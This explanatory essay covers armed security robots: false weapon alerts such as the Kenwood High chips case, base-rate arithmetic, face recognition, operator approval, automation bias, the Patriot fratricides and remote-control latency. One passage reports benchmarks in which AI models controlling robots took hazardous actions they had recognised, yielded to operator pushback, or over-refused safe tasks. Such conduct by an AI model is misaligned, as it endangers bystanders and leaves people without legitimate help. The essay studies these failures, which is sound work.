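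According to the lawsuit, she passed a screenshot to the school's officer, who forwarded it to the police. She also told him that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica. If so, her doubt was lost within minutes, because the first officer to arrive was responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The students say the officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns.

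At least six police cars came. Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him, searched him and found the bag. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* puts the cancellation after the search, but the school system's timeline puts it 17 minutes before the police arrived. Allen, a bystander like the man returning the phone, later went into therapy. He and his friends sued the school system, the police and Omnilert in November 2026, and no court has ruled on their claims.

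Omnilert and the inspector general disagree about what caused the false alert. Omnilert blames the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way Allen held it. The inspector general concluded that the position and angle of his hand triggered the alert, with an unidentified item sticking out slightly beyond his fingers, and that the bag did not. The inspector general's explanation is more worrying, because a phone held at the wrong angle might trigger an alert too. Omnilert has claimed that its system distinguishes guns from mobile phones and hand tools, according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*.

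All four students are black. The inspector general found no bias in the software, which looks at objects and takes no account of race. But software that never uses race as an input can still make more mistakes with dark-skinned people, for instance if cameras capture them less clearly at dusk. To rule that out, somebody would have to compare how often the software wrongly flags black and white students. Allen's grandfather also asks whether the principal would have raised the alarm about white boys, which testing the software can't show.

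The following month, police went to Parkville High, in the same county, after another AI alert about a possible gun, and found no threat, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

### Why most alarms are false

A *false positive* is an alarm about a threat that isn't there. The *base rate* is how common real threats are among the people a robot observes, and outside most hotels it is tiny. When the base rate is that low, even a very accurate detector will produce far more false positives than correct alarms.

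Suppose that patrol robots observe one million people, of whom 10 are armed attackers. The detector finds 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It will raise about 10 correct alarms (9.9 on average) and about 1,000 false ones, because 0.1% of 999,990 is 1,000. Only about 1% of its alarms are correct. This share is the *positive predictive value*, or PPV, and the general formula is:

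PPV = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here *s* is the share of attackers the detector finds, *f* is the share of innocent people it flags and *b* is the base rate. In the example, *s* is 0.99, *f* is 0.001 and *b* is 0.00001, so the PPV is 0.0098. The same detector does very differently in places with different base rates:

| Attackers per million people | Correct alarms | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
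| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 900 | 99% |

Finding every attacker instead of 99% of them would barely change the share of alarms that are correct (the PPV). Reducing false alarms helps much more, but with 10 attackers per million people, a detector that wrongly flags more than about one innocent person in 100,000 will still produce more false alarms than correct ones.

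The records in Baltimore County fit this arithmetic. Omnilert has sent staff there thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required calling the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reported that the students' lawsuit describes the rest as false positives. Some of those may have been correct, because an alert about a school police officer's pistol, for example, wouldn't need a police response. But very few of the alerts were about someone dangerous.

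The software could still look excellent to someone watching a single camera. The students' lawyer says the county gets 12 false alarms a day, but the inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so each would average about one false alarm every two years.

An alert can carry a score of 90% even when fewer than 1% of alerts need the police, because the score reflects how much a picture resembles the guns in the software's training examples. It isn't usually adjusted for how rare guns are at a place like football practice. Half of the pictures in Egiazarov and colleagues' tests contained part of a rifle. A detector that does well on such a test can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm outside a school, where guns are much rarer.

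Companies can also make a detector sound better by giving its error rate per picture. A robot's camera takes many pictures of each person who walks by. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of pictures and checked 100 of each person, and the errors were independent, it would flag almost 10% of innocent people at least once. Real errors tend to repeat from one picture to the next, so the true figure would be lower, but a buyer should still ask for the number of false alarms per person or per day.

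The last rows of the table are the best case for armed robots. If police send one into a building where someone is shooting, perhaps one person in ten inside is an attacker, and nearly all of the robot's alarms would then be correct. But some of the people it correctly detects carrying guns may be guards or plain-clothes officers trying to stop the attack, and the robot should not spray them.

A human reviewer can dismiss most false alarms if she sees enough to recognise them, as the three officials in Baltimore County did. In the example with 10 attackers per million, a robot that acted on every alarm by itself would spray about 100 innocent people for every attacker.

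### Identifying the person

Some patrol machines, including Dubai's driverless patrol car and the Chinese RT-G ball, are also supposed to recognise people wanted by the police. Face-recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for stored photographs. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a score above a set threshold counts as a match. Lowering the threshold helps the software find wanted people who are wearing hats or standing in bad light, but also makes it more likely to match strangers who look alike.

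A longer watch list also causes more false matches, because the software compares every passer-by with everyone on the list. If one comparison in 100,000 gives a false match and the list contains 1,000 people, about 1% of innocent passers-by will match somebody. In a station with 50,000 passengers a day, about 500 people would be wrongly matched daily.

Detectives often use the software differently, taking a face from, say, a shop's security camera and searching a database for the closest matches. Somebody will come top of the list even if the thief isn't in the database. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters after software had linked his old driving-licence photo to blurry footage of a man stealing watches. He wasn't the thief, but they held him for about 30 hours. In 2023 police in the same city arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight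 months pregnant, for a carjacking after another false match.

Williams and Woodruff are both black. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms in 2019. When comparing one photo with another, many of them falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Results differed a lot between algorithms, so it matters which one a robot uses.

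The Detroit detectives had months to check the match with Williams before they arrested him, but an operator with a robot outside a hotel would have seconds to check one.

Even a correct match doesn't show that the person is a threat, because a man wanted for burglary may only be walking past.

### Guessing what someone intends

Cameras can't measure intent, so software has to infer it from signs such as how fast someone is approaching, whether an arm goes up or whether two people are grappling. Developers usually train it on video clips that people have labelled as violent or normal, and the output is again a score. With a high threshold, the software waits until the behaviour is unmistakable, by which time the client may have been stabbed. Lowering the threshold lets it react sooner, but it also reacts to harmless behaviour, such as someone running for a bus.

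Toy guns can lead software to the wrong conclusion even when it correctly detects what is happening. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (Colledanchise, 2021) describes a hypothetical case in which police send a drone into an abandoned building after a report of trespassers. The trespassers are playing airsoft, a game with replica guns that fire plastic pellets. The drone detects a woman firing a rifle at a man and stuns her with a Taser.

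The story is invented, but Colledanchise points out that people make this mistake too, and cites two real police shootings. In Sweden, officers killed a disabled man carrying a toy gun. In the other shooting, an officer fired at an autistic man holding a toy truck because he thought the man had taken his therapist hostage, and the bullet hit the therapist.

Software can also mistake a defender for the attacker. Suppose the running man outside the hotel does have a knife, and a passer-by tackles him and grabs it before the robot turns its camera towards them. A program that detects fights might correctly report a fight with a weapon, but the footage would not show who started it. A robot that targets whoever is holding the knife would then spray the passer-by who had just saved its client.

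A warning may not make a robot safer, because its software then has to interpret the response. A deaf woman who keeps walking after a spoken order looks the same on camera as someone defying it. So does a tourist who doesn't speak the language, or a teenager with headphones on. The confused man in the *Trusting Robocop* video walked towards the robot after its warning, and it blinded him with a strobe light.

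Frightened people may freeze or run away, and software could treat either as a sign of guilt. Police officers can do the same. According to the lawsuit, after officers searched Allen and his friends at Kenwood, one of them said, "Hey, thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem".

The robot itself may frighten people. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) examines when a person in the United States may lawfully hit a robot. American self-defence law generally requires a reasonable belief that physical harm is imminent and a response in proportion to the threat. The belief doesn't have to be correct, so someone who reasonably thinks that a robot is about to hurt them may defend themselves even if it was only moving past them.

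The second requirement is easier to meet against a robot than against a human. A robot is property and has no right to preserve itself, so a person may be justified in destroying it over a fairly minor threat. Zhu and colleagues also argue that courts should be more lenient in judging whether a person's fear of a robot was reasonable, because people have a lifetime of practice reading other people and almost none reading robots.

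A robot can scare someone even when it follows good navigation practice, as in these three scenarios. In the first, a robot keeps a polite distance behind a person walking home alone at night, then speeds up to overtake. In the second, a robot tries to stay visible to a person at a bus stop by keeping to the centre of their view, so it blocks the bus numbers and seems fixated on them. In the third, a legged robot bumps into someone at a blind corner and sits down. Its designers meant this as a safe response, but it alarms the person more.

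The situations are hypothetical, and a court might well decide that it isn't reasonable to smash a robot that has just sat down. The first situation is more convincing, since most people would be nervous about something quietly following them in the dark.

Zhu and colleagues don't discuss what happens if the robot is armed and its software treats a kick as an attack. The software would then classify a person as hostile for lawfully fending off a patrol robot. If the robot moves closer to block her, she has better grounds for fear and may hit it harder, which raises her threat score again. To avoid this, the software should not count a blow against the robot itself as a reason for force. This is difficult for a bodyguard robot standing next to its client, because a kick aimed at the robot may look much like one aimed at the client.

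Zhu and colleagues want companies to say publicly that a person's safety always comes before the robot's, even if the robot breaks. They also suggest making robots noticeable rather than quiet, and using standard light colours to tell strangers what a robot is doing. These measures would probably prevent some fights, but the lights wouldn't help blind people.

### Choosing a response

After the software estimates the threat, it or the operator picks from a graded list of responses, such as warning the person, blocking his path or using pepper spray. Each response should have its own threshold, because a mistaken warning only annoys an innocent person, while mistaken use of pepper spray may leave him needing a doctor. For example, a robot might warn people at a threat score of 0.3, block them at 0.7 and spray them only at 0.95.

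Setting the threshold for spray means deciding how many innocent people may be hurt to stop one attacker. Suppose a company counts one unstopped stabbing as *C* times as bad as one wrongful spraying. If it only wants to minimise total harm, and spray always works, its robots should spray whenever the probability that someone is an attacker exceeds 1/(1 + *C*). If *C* is 200, this threshold is about 0.5%. In the example with 10 attackers per million, about 1% of alarms are correct, so the robots would spray everyone they flagged, about 1,000 innocent people and 10 attackers.

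The arithmetic is plausible, since many people would agree that a stabbing is 200 times as bad as being pepper-sprayed, but a court would be unlikely to accept a 1% chance as a good enough reason to use force on somebody. The calculation also leaves out milder options, which is probably its biggest mistake. If the robot can move between the man and the client, or shout, it may have time to find out which of the 1,010 people are dangerous.

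Some newer robots use a vision-language model instead of a separate detector and a list of thresholds. The model selects the robot's action from images of the scene and text instructions. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six of these models on eleven laboratory and household tasks, each of which combined a harmless instruction with a hazard somewhere in the scene. The 11,480 trials took place in settings ranging from a chat about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated robot arm.

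The models chose a hazardous action in 14% of trials in chat and 47% in the simulator. The worst-affected model's rate rose from 2% to 80%. Most of the increase came from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models also gave in about twice as often when an operator pushed back while they were controlling a robot as they did in chat.

In 73% of the unsafe trials, the model identified the hazard before it acted, so a better camera wouldn't have prevented most of these failures. A security robot with the same weakness might identify the object in a running man's hand as probably a phone and still spray him. The safest models showed signs of refusing safe tasks, and a guard robot with that tendency might not protect its client from a real knife attack.

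*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) is a similar benchmark for models that turn pictures and instructions directly into a robot's movements. It tests eight such models and separates hazards a model has to understand from physical ones, such as obstacles in the robot's way. The distinction matters because a guard robot could judge the running man correctly and still drive into the pram.

Neither benchmark tests whether a model can judge if a stranger is dangerous, which a guard robot would have to do. Alt's tasks come from laboratories and homes, so the 47% can't be used to estimate how often a security robot would hurt someone. The results do show that a manufacturer can't establish that a robot is safe by asking its model what it would do about an intruder, because the same model may act differently when it controls the robot.

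## Human approval: how it works and when it fails to catch an error

Companies that arm robots rely on the operator to catch the software's mistakes. Whether she can depends on what she sees, how long she has to decide, and how the robot responds to her decision.

### What the operator approves

Outside the hotel, the software flags the running man and the robot sends an approval request to a control room. A bare request might contain a still picture with a box around the man, the label "knife, 0.90" and two buttons. A more useful one would add the software's proposed response, live video wide enough to include the client and the woman with the pram, and a recording from just before the alarm. If the recording starts early enough, the operator may see the man getting out of the client's taxi.

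The operator's approval should cover one person, one action and a short time, such as one burst of spray at one man within the next three seconds. A button marked "Confirm threat" is much vaguer. A program could treat pressing it as permission to spray the man repeatedly, or to spray a friend running behind him.

A robot can apply even a precise approval to the wrong person. Tracking software usually gives each person in the picture a number and follows them from frame to frame. When two people cross in front of the camera, the software can swap their numbers. If the operator approves force against a man numbered 14, and the software then gives that number to a passer-by who is tackling him, the robot may spray the passer-by.

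An approval should therefore lapse when the scene changes. The robot should need a new one if the man stops or drops what he is holding, if the tracker loses him, or if somebody steps into the path of the spray. But the software that detects these changes may be the same software that mistook a phone for a knife. A time limit is a useful backup because it doesn't depend on recognising anything, although a very short one may run out before the approval reaches the robot.

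If nobody answers, a robot that needs approval doesn't spray, but the countdown robot does. Both can still shout or move in front of the client while they wait.

### Approving in advance

A person can also approve a whole class of uses beforehand. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) calls this "prior control", in contrast to "realtime control", where a person decides as the problem arises. With prior control, the person has more time to think but knows less about the situation. The paper gives a guided torpedo as an easy case, because people have already chosen its target when they launch it. A naval mine that explodes when it detects a certain type of ship by its sound is harder to classify, because nobody chose that particular ship.

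A robot with standing orders to spray anyone who enters a warehouse after midnight is under prior control. The manager who gives the orders has time to call a lawyer, but he can't know who will come in or why.

Advance approval is easier to defend for mild responses. Before a trip, the client's guards could agree that the robot may warn people or block their path without asking, but must ask each time before spraying anyone. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend a similar mix for military teams, in which people make as many decisions as possible in advance but can still make last-minute changes.

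They also argue that human control is meaningful only if the person has enough time and understands the situation. By that test, a three-second approval based on one blurry picture is no more meaningful than a three-second veto.

### How many false alarms get through

In the earlier example, a detector that scans a million people raises about 10 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. Suppose an operator reviews them all and judges 95% of each kind correctly. On average, she approves 9.5 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so about 16% of her approvals are right.

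This is much better than the software's 1% on its own, and it spares 950 innocent people, but about five of every six people the robot sprays are still innocent.

The odds that an alarm is correct start at 1 to 100. The operator approves 95% of correct alarms and 5% of false ones, so the odds that an approved alarm is correct are 19 times as high (0.95/0.05), or 19 to 100. This means about 16% of her approvals (19/119) are right. For half of them to be right, the odds would have to be 100 times as high as at the start. If she still approved 95% of correct alarms, she could approve only about one false alarm in 105.

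Now suppose that she approves some alarms without checking them, perhaps because she is tired, and judges the rest as well as before:

| Share of alarms approved without checking | Correct alarms approved | False alarms approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 50 | 16% |
| 10% | 9.6 | 145 | 6% |
| 25% | 9.6 | 288 | 3% |
| 50% | 9.8 | 525 | 2% |
| All | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

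If the reviewer approves one alarm in ten without checking it, the number of innocent people sprayed nearly triples. If she approves half of them without checking, her review raises the share of correct approvals only from 1% to 2%.

The table also covers a careful operator who has a veto but is sometimes away from her screen. If she misses 10% of the alarms, the robot sprays on all of those, and the second row applies. If the robot needed her approval instead, with the same absences it would spray one fewer attacker, but it would spray 45 innocent people instead of 145.

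These figures assume that she judges every false alarm equally well, which is too optimistic. The false alarms are pictures that the software misclassified, and some of them would fool a person too. Suppose that in 200 of the 1,000, the light or the angle makes the phone look like a knife, and she judges only half of those correctly. She then approves 100 of those 200 and 40 of the other 800. Only about 6% of her approvals are correct, even though she checked every alarm carefully.

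If the camera never captured a detail, the person approving force needs evidence that the software didn't have, such as a view from another camera or a report from a guard on the pavement. A sharper screen wouldn't help, because the detail isn't in the footage.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when one's own evidence contradicts it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how far people follow a robot's advice in a simulated drone war. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to say which symbol had been on it. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participants answered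 again and decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot's advice was random. It had warned the participants that it could make mistakes, and they never found out whether they or the robot had been right.

| Result | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
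| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After the robot disagreed, the online participants did worse than if they had tossed a coin.

Some participants saw a humanoid robot on screen, and others saw a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box. They changed their identification 67.9% of the time with the humanoid and 65.1% with the text box. The text-box result matters for security work because an alarm on a control-room screen is much more like a text box than a talking humanoid.

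Participants had good reason to doubt themselves because the task relied on brief glimpses and memory. In the laboratory, those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it. An operator with a clear live picture would probably defer to the robot less often, but one with three seconds and a dark image is in much the same position as the participants. Holbrook and colleagues say their task looks nothing like real military procedures, and they want tests on soldiers and police.

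*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a more realistic task and a much larger sample, 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They usually then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer, which they did 23% of the time.

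Participants with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that they did so 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they only partly measure how much the advice misled people.

The newest version of this experiment addresses that problem. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group.

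Those percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. If operators approved false alarms at those rates, robots would spray about 80 or 180 innocent people for every 1,000 false alarms. This is only a rough guide, because identifying aircraft is different from guard work.

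Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that the cadets' training made the difference. The cadets were also better at the task. They answered 77% correctly during practice, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing, but adjusting for practice scores didn't remove the gap between the groups. The two surveys were also three years apart, and many people used AI for the first time during those years.

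Both groups also reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Judging from the trial counts, this figure seems to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it. If so, it greatly exaggerates how often people turned down good advice, and may not reflect deep distrust of machines.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. A manufacturer's claims about its detector may therefore affect how often operators press "approve", even if the claims are false.

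*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of robot and human advisers in military ethical dilemmas, is more reassuring. Nobody who received the robot's advice reported following it blindly, and one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." However, these are participants' own accounts of their reasoning, whereas Holbrook and colleagues recorded what people did. People may also distrust a computer's moral judgment but still trust it to identify objects. An operator might never let software decide whether a thief deserves to be sprayed, but accept without question its report that he is holding a knife.

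### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, explains how this happened. The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

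On 22 March a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The Tornado didn't respond to the electronic signal used to check whether an aircraft is friendly, most likely because of a power fault. The Patriot crew fired, killing Kevin Main and David Williams.

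According to the British Ministry of Defence, the crew had about a minute to decide, but their training had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) quotes more of the ministry's findings. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types from around the world rather than the threat from Iraq. The crew's training hadn't focused on recognising false alarms. The crew followed its self-defence rules in approving the shot, but it still killed two allies. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that the misidentification was the immediate cause but that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004).

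Theodore Postol, a weapons expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told The Register that the Tornado was flying at less than half the speed of the only such missile in the area. If he is right, the crew might have had independent evidence that the classification was wrong. The unit's data recorder was apparently off, so it is hard to know what the crew saw.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a "second look" before the Patriot system fired. They kept it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone switched them to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, but the units under him were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher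 fired. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

The second look was a reasonable idea, but the order to get ready also worked as an order to fire. A guard company could make the same mistake. Suppose a robot's spray is switched off but its countdown software keeps running, and the countdown for the man outside the hotel has already reached zero. A supervisor who switches the spray on just to be prepared would set it off.

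An army general described the Patriot crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very bad at this kind of monitoring, and that a poorly trained crew turns the Patriot into "a de facto fully automated system". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* describes an army review that blamed the designers as well as the crews, because the designers had automated functions without enough thought about how that would affect the operators.

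The army later trained crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley says similar errors still occurred in tests, especially in situations the operators hadn't seen before. The Air Force also stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation. This added a real human decision, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so the rule in practice took the Patriot out of the war.

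Teaching operators to distrust the computer won't prevent every error. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

A guard with a camera has one advantage over a Patriot crew because she can see the man and not just a symbol. But she probably has far less training, and if he is fifteen metres from the client, she has only seconds to decide, while the crew had a minute.

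### Does requiring approval make faulty robots acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect. London police, for example, overrated the matches from their face-recognition software. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can answer complaints about the software by pointing to the person who checks it. He also says, in a Financial Times article quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green*, that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through.

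How much an operator protects people depends on what the company would have done without her. In the example with 1,000 false alarms, a robot acting alone would spray 100 innocent people for every attacker, and nobody would buy it. With an operator who is right 95% of the time, a company might well buy it, and about 50 innocent people would be sprayed. That is 950 fewer than if the robot acted alone. But if the company would otherwise have bought an unarmed robot, her approval role made those 50 sprayings possible.

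Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its human oversight works, before putting the algorithm into use. This requirement suits a police force better than a shopping centre, which doesn't normally have to justify its equipment to the public. He also doubts that explaining the software's output or improving training would solve the problem.

### Ways to improve the review

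One reply to Green is that most approval steps are badly designed and better ones would work. Researchers have measured some improvements, though mostly with systems unlike guard robots.

One approach is to have the operator say what is in the man's hand before she sees the machine's label, "knife, 0.90". Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. Their own results are less encouraging, because participants had already committed to an answer before the robot gave its own, and most still changed theirs when the two differed. It might work better to prevent the operator from changing her answer. If she answers "phone" and the software labels the object "knife", the robot could be made not to spray.

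The same approach favours independent evidence, such as a second camera angle. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 research review that found the most effective designs get people to question the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow may increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Requiring a reason for each approval might also make the operator look harder. The system could make her choose between "I can see a blade" and "he is running at the client", and the second is clearly not enough to justify using spray. But choosing takes time, and after a few hundred alarms she may click the first option out of habit.

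Adding a second reviewer can stop most false alarms, but it helps less when the same picture misleads both reviewers. If two operators who are each right 95% of the time must both approve, and their mistakes are unrelated, they would approve only 2.5 of the 1,000 false alarms on average, and 78% of approvals would be right. They would also fail to approve spraying about one of the 10 attackers. With the 200 deceptive pictures described earlier, even two people who guessed independently would approve 50 of them, and only about 15% of approvals would be right. At Kenwood High School, a second group of reviewers rejected the alert that Omnilert's team had passed on, but they took about two minutes.

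Limits on workload are easier to justify. Suppose each alarm takes 30 seconds to review and 60 arrive an hour at random times. The operator is busy half the time, so a new alarm has about a 50% chance of arriving while she is reviewing another. At six alarms an hour, the chance is 5%. Giving one operator more robots to watch saves the company wages but makes her more likely to rush or miss an alarm.

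Finally, a company can plant false alarms and count how many its operators approve. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags to see whether screeners notice. Planted false alarms would be most useful where the software is usually right, because a better detector could make its operator worse at catching the mistakes that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

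Where 99% of alarms are false, as in the hotel example, the operator is more likely to get used to pressing "reject" and dismiss a real attacker, so the company should also plant realistic fake attacks. It must disconnect the weapon during any test, and the operator must not be able to tell a test from a real alarm. Otherwise, she may start approving force because she thinks the alarm is probably a test.

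Planted alarms would also provide the evidence Green asks for. If a company says that a person approves every use of force, a buyer should ask what share of planted false alarms its operators approve when they have only as much time as they would have in a real incident.

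## Remote control: delay, lost connections and stopping the robot

An operator may be right to approve spraying a man armed with a knife but still hit a nearby woman with a pram because the spray is badly aimed. In teleoperation, the operator aims using video that is always slightly out of date, and her commands take time to reach the robot. The connection may also fail while the robot is moving.

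### Where the delay comes from

Teleoperation is a cycle. A camera on the robot takes a picture, and a computer encodes it, compressing it to fit through the data link. The network carries it to the control room, where another computer decodes it and a screen displays it. The operator reacts and moves a joystick. Her command goes back over the network, the robot moves, and the camera shows her the result.

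Engineers call the delay from camera to screen "glass-to-glass" latency. *TeleMultiStream* (2026), which describes a system for operating robots through a headset, breaks it down into conversion, encoding, transmission, decoding, rendering and the waiting between these steps. The camera and the display also add delay.

The network may cause only a small part of the delay. *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (2026) describes tests of Yui, a humanoid robot that a person operates from a distance. Messages took about 0.04 seconds to cross the network and come back, but the picture reached the operator 0.45 seconds late. Most of that delay arose in the equipment at either end, so a faster network would barely have helped.

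Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured the delay in remote driving, excluding the operator's reaction time. They put motion sensors on an operator's steering wheel and on that of a parked car in Luxembourg. When the car's wheel moved, a small light came on in front of the car's camera, and a sensor on the operator's screen detected the light. Over ordinary 4G and 5G networks, the total delay averaged about half a second, and up to 60% of it came between the operator turning the wheel and the car's wheel moving.

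People add a delay of their own. Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza (2021), in *Human-Piloted Drone Racing*, tracked the eyes of 21 experienced drone pilots in a simulator and found that their steering followed their eye movements by 0.22 seconds on average. Adding this to rounded figures from the car gives:

| Part of the cycle | Delay |
|---|---|
| Camera to screen | 0.20 s |
| Operator's eyes to hands | 0.22 s |
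| Command to movement | 0.30 s |
| Total | 0.72 s |

The total is only a rough guide. Drones can respond faster than a car's steering, and *Embodied Flight with a Drone* (2017) measured a delay of 0.048 seconds from a drone's camera to the pilot's goggles over a direct radio link. But the racing pilots knew where the next gate was, and they would probably take longer than 0.22 seconds to react to a child who steps out of a classroom.

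### How far the robot moves in that time

A drone flying at 80 mph covers about 36 metres per second, so it travels about 9 metres during a delay of 0.25 seconds. A child running at three metres per second moves less than one metre in the same time. The table gives distances for other speeds and delays:

| Moving at | 0.25 s | 0.5 s | 0.72 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, 80 mph | 8.9 m | 17.9 m | 25.7 m |
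| Drone, 50 mph | 5.6 m | 11.2 m | 16.1 m |
| Drone, 30 mph | 3.4 m | 6.7 m | 9.7 m |
| Running child, 3 m/s | 0.8 m | 1.5 m | 2.2 m |
| Patrol robot at walking pace, 1.5 m/s | 0.4 m | 0.8 m | 1.1 m |

Most of the error comes from the drone's own movement, and a pilot can learn to allow for that by turning early. But if a child runs out of a doorway nine metres ahead, a drone flying at 80 mph will reach the doorway before the pilot's command takes effect.

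Turning early also works badly if the delay varies. In the Yui tests, control messages usually made the round trip in about 0.04 seconds, but the slowest took 0.22 seconds.

A drone that brakes about as hard as a car in an emergency stop (slowing by 10 metres per second every second) needs 25 metres to stop from 50 mph, in addition to the distance it covers before it starts to brake. The pilot would usually do better to swerve, if there is space with nobody in it.

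Delay matters much less for a patrol robot moving at walking pace, but it can still make a spray miss. The running man outside the hotel covers more than a metre in a quarter of a second, so the spray could instead hit the person behind him, who may be the client.

### What the picture leaves out

Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza point out that racing pilots see through a single camera with a limited field of view, while a driver sees a wide scene with both eyes. With one camera, a pilot has to judge distance mainly from how large things look and how quickly they grow. In the simulator, the camera covered 120 degrees but the monitor filled only about 47 degrees of the pilot's vision, which makes everything look smaller and further away than it would in person. A pilot who misjudges the distance may spray too early or not realise that a student is standing in front of the target.

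Zooming in helps the operator tell a phone from a knife, but it can leave a bystander, such as a woman with a pram, out of view. A reader quoted in Police1's *Can drones help police stop school shooters?* described this narrow view as looking "through the straw of a drone camera feed".

Pilots who have never been inside a building also need a map. If the school has put up a wall since the map was made, the pilot loses time finding another way round. A wrong room number is worse. If a teacher reports a gunman in room 12 and the school has renumbered its classrooms, the pilot may fly the drone into a room full of hiding students, expecting to find a gunman.

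### The school drones

Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas, wants to fly drones at school shooters. Its chief executive, Justin Marston, took the idea from the small drones that Ukraine uses against Russian soldiers. The company sells the system as Campus Guardian Angel. Its drones weigh four to six pounds, according to The Washington Times (2025), and sit in boxes around the school.

School staff raise the alarm with an app or a panic button. An AI camera that detects a weapon can also raise it, according to DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways*. This would expose the system to false alarms like the one set off by a bag of Doritos at Kenwood High School. Pilots in Austin then fly the drones over the internet. Many of them come from drone racing, and some are only 18. One colleague tracks the suspect, another picks the best views from the school's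 cameras, and others talk to teachers and police, as Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings* describes.

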